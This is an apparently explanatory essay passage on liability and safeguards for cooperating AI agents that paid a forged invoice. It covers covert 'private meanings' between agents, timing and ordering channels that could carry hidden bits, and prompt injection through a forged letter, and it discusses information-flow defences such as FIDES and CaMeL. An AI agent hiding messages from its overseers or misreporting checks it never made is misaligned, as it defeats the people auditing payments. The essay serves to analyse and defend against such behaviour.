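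If the evidence still doesn't explain the damage, the owner can rely on the directive's presumptions. A court must presume that a product was defective if its supplier fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product doesn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the owner even after disclosure, she has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions.

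Proving a private meaning between two agents seems a good example of excessive difficulty, so the owner might win without anyone finding out what "looks in order" meant to the planner. That is probably fair to her, but it also means that a judgment against a supplier can be weak evidence of what went wrong.

The disclosure rule may encourage suppliers to keep fewer records, because it covers only evidence at their disposal. A supplier that never saved its agent's memory cannot disclose it. But missing records could help the owner show that she faces excessive difficulty.

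A supplier might object that the private meaning developed after it sold the agent. Normally a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose later. It loses that defence if the defect is due to software it still controls, for instance because it can supply updates. A court judging whether a product is defective must also consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. Both factors could matter a great deal for agents that learn each other's habits.

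If several suppliers are liable, the owner can claim the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can then pursue the others under national law. The directive's presumptions are meant for people claiming compensation for damage, and nothing in the directive clearly extends them to a supplier trying to recover what it paid. The suppliers are therefore left to dispute which agent was at fault, and each holds only part of the record. The invoice company faces the same kind of dispute from the start, so its contracts should give it rights to transcripts, saved memory and replays.

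### Messages with less room to hide anything

Drexler's example of a well-bounded service is machine translation, which takes in a string of text and returns another. But a string of text can contain almost anything, so it is a loose interface. Agents that write to one another in English have the same loose interface, though the company could give them a more restrictive one.

A field with four permitted values can carry at most 2 bits, while a 200-token report with one free yes-or-no choice at each token can carry 200 bits. Suppose the form proposed earlier for the researcher's reports has two values for whether the invoice matches the order, two for whether the researcher checked the bank details, and four for the method (phone, letter, earlier record or none). The form then has $2\times2\times4=16$ possible combinations, so it can carry at most 4 bits.

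Four bits is twice what each message could carry in the earlier example with four equally good wordings. So the form's small capacity isn't what makes it safer. All four wordings were true, so the researcher could choose freely among them. On the form, only one combination is true for a given invoice. If $F$ stands for the facts that the form asks about, the room for hidden content in a truthful message is at most

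$$H(M\mid F),$$

the uncertainty about the message that remains for someone who knows the facts. For a form with clear and exclusive values, this is zero. To pass on anything else, the researcher has to enter something false, and the company can catch that by comparing the form with the record of tool calls. This protection disappears if the designer adds near-synonyms such as "matched" and "verified", because the researcher then has a free choice again.

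A form also makes fault much easier to assign, because nobody has to interpret a phrase. If the researcher entered "checked by phone" and there was no call, the researcher's supplier has to explain the false statement. If it entered "not checked" and the planner approved the invoice anyway, the planner's supplier has to explain the approval. However, the form doesn't show whether the payment agent had already scheduled the transfer, or whether someone changed the account number afterwards.

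The sender may still control when its messages go out. If the planner can distinguish eight possible sending times, the choice among them carries 3 bits, almost as much as the form. Ten reports can be sent in $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ different orders, so their order can carry nearly 22 bits. The message software could remove most of this freedom by holding the reports and releasing them at fixed times, sorted by invoice number, but this would delay urgent payments.

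The company could add a free-text note for anything the form doesn't cover, such as a changed letterhead on the roofer's invoice, and send it to an employee and not to the planner. The researcher could still report its suspicion, and the planner could not learn a private meaning from notes it never sees, but the employee would have to read them.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control restricts which data may influence an action, so agents can keep using free text for much of their work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) applies it to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an e-mail or web page that an agent will read. The paper's system, FIDES, labels every piece of data by who may see it and whether its source is trusted. Data that combines several sources carries the restrictions of all of them. If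 Anna and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of both. Before any tool call with consequences, an ordinary program checks the labels against a security policy and blocks the call if it violates the policy.

In the roofer's case, the forged letter about new bank details would have carried an untrusted label. If that label had stayed with the account number when the planner copied the number into the contractor file, a rule against paying untrusted accounts would have stopped the transfer at 9:09.

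Labels can easily make an agent useless, however. Once the agent reads one untrusted e-mail, its context contains untrusted text, and the policy may block most of its later actions. FIDES avoids this by storing such data in a variable. Only the variable's name enters the model's context, but the model can still pass the contents to a tool. This is enough for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, such as forwarding an invoice to the accounts department, where the same steps are right whatever the data contains. Deciding whether an invoice matches an order falls outside this category because the right step depends on the invoice's contents.

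For tasks of that kind, FIDES can have a second model read the variable. This model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A forged letter could still cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't pass an instruction to the main model through a yes-or-no reply.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents under attack. With suitable policies, it stopped every injection attack. With the policy checks switched off, its extra steps made it 6.3% less useful than a basic agent. With the checks applied to both agents, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the basic agent using GPT-4o and 16% more using OpenAI's o1, presumably because the policy blocked the basic agent more often. Hiding data in variables therefore seems to recover some of the usefulness lost when a company enforces such a policy. Both models are old by now, and AgentDojo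 tests single agents with tools, so the effect on usefulness could be quite different for several agents from different suppliers.

These results don't apply to agents that use words with private meanings. Costa and colleagues assume that the model and its instructions can be trusted and that the attack comes through the data. The researcher's report would probably count as trusted, and the policy program could not determine from its label that "look in order" meant "not checked". The tracking also follows data that an agent copies or processes, but not everything an observer could infer from the agent's choice of action.

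For an auditor, the most useful by-product may be a record of where each value came from. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a review, describes CaMeL, a system that tracks which values depend on which others and checks its policies at each tool call. A stored copy of those dependencies would have shown that the account number came from the morning's e-mail and not from the researcher. An auditor could then have ruled out the researcher's supplier as the source of the wrong number, which was not possible from the message log.

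The review also describes multi-CaMeL, which extends the idea to several agents. It sends trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels, so the data never reaches the part of the receiving agent's context that holds its instructions. For this to work across three suppliers, their products would have to use compatible labels, and each supplier would have to rely on the others' labels. If the planner's software dropped the untrusted label when it wrote to the contractor file, the payment agent would see an ordinary account number and pay.
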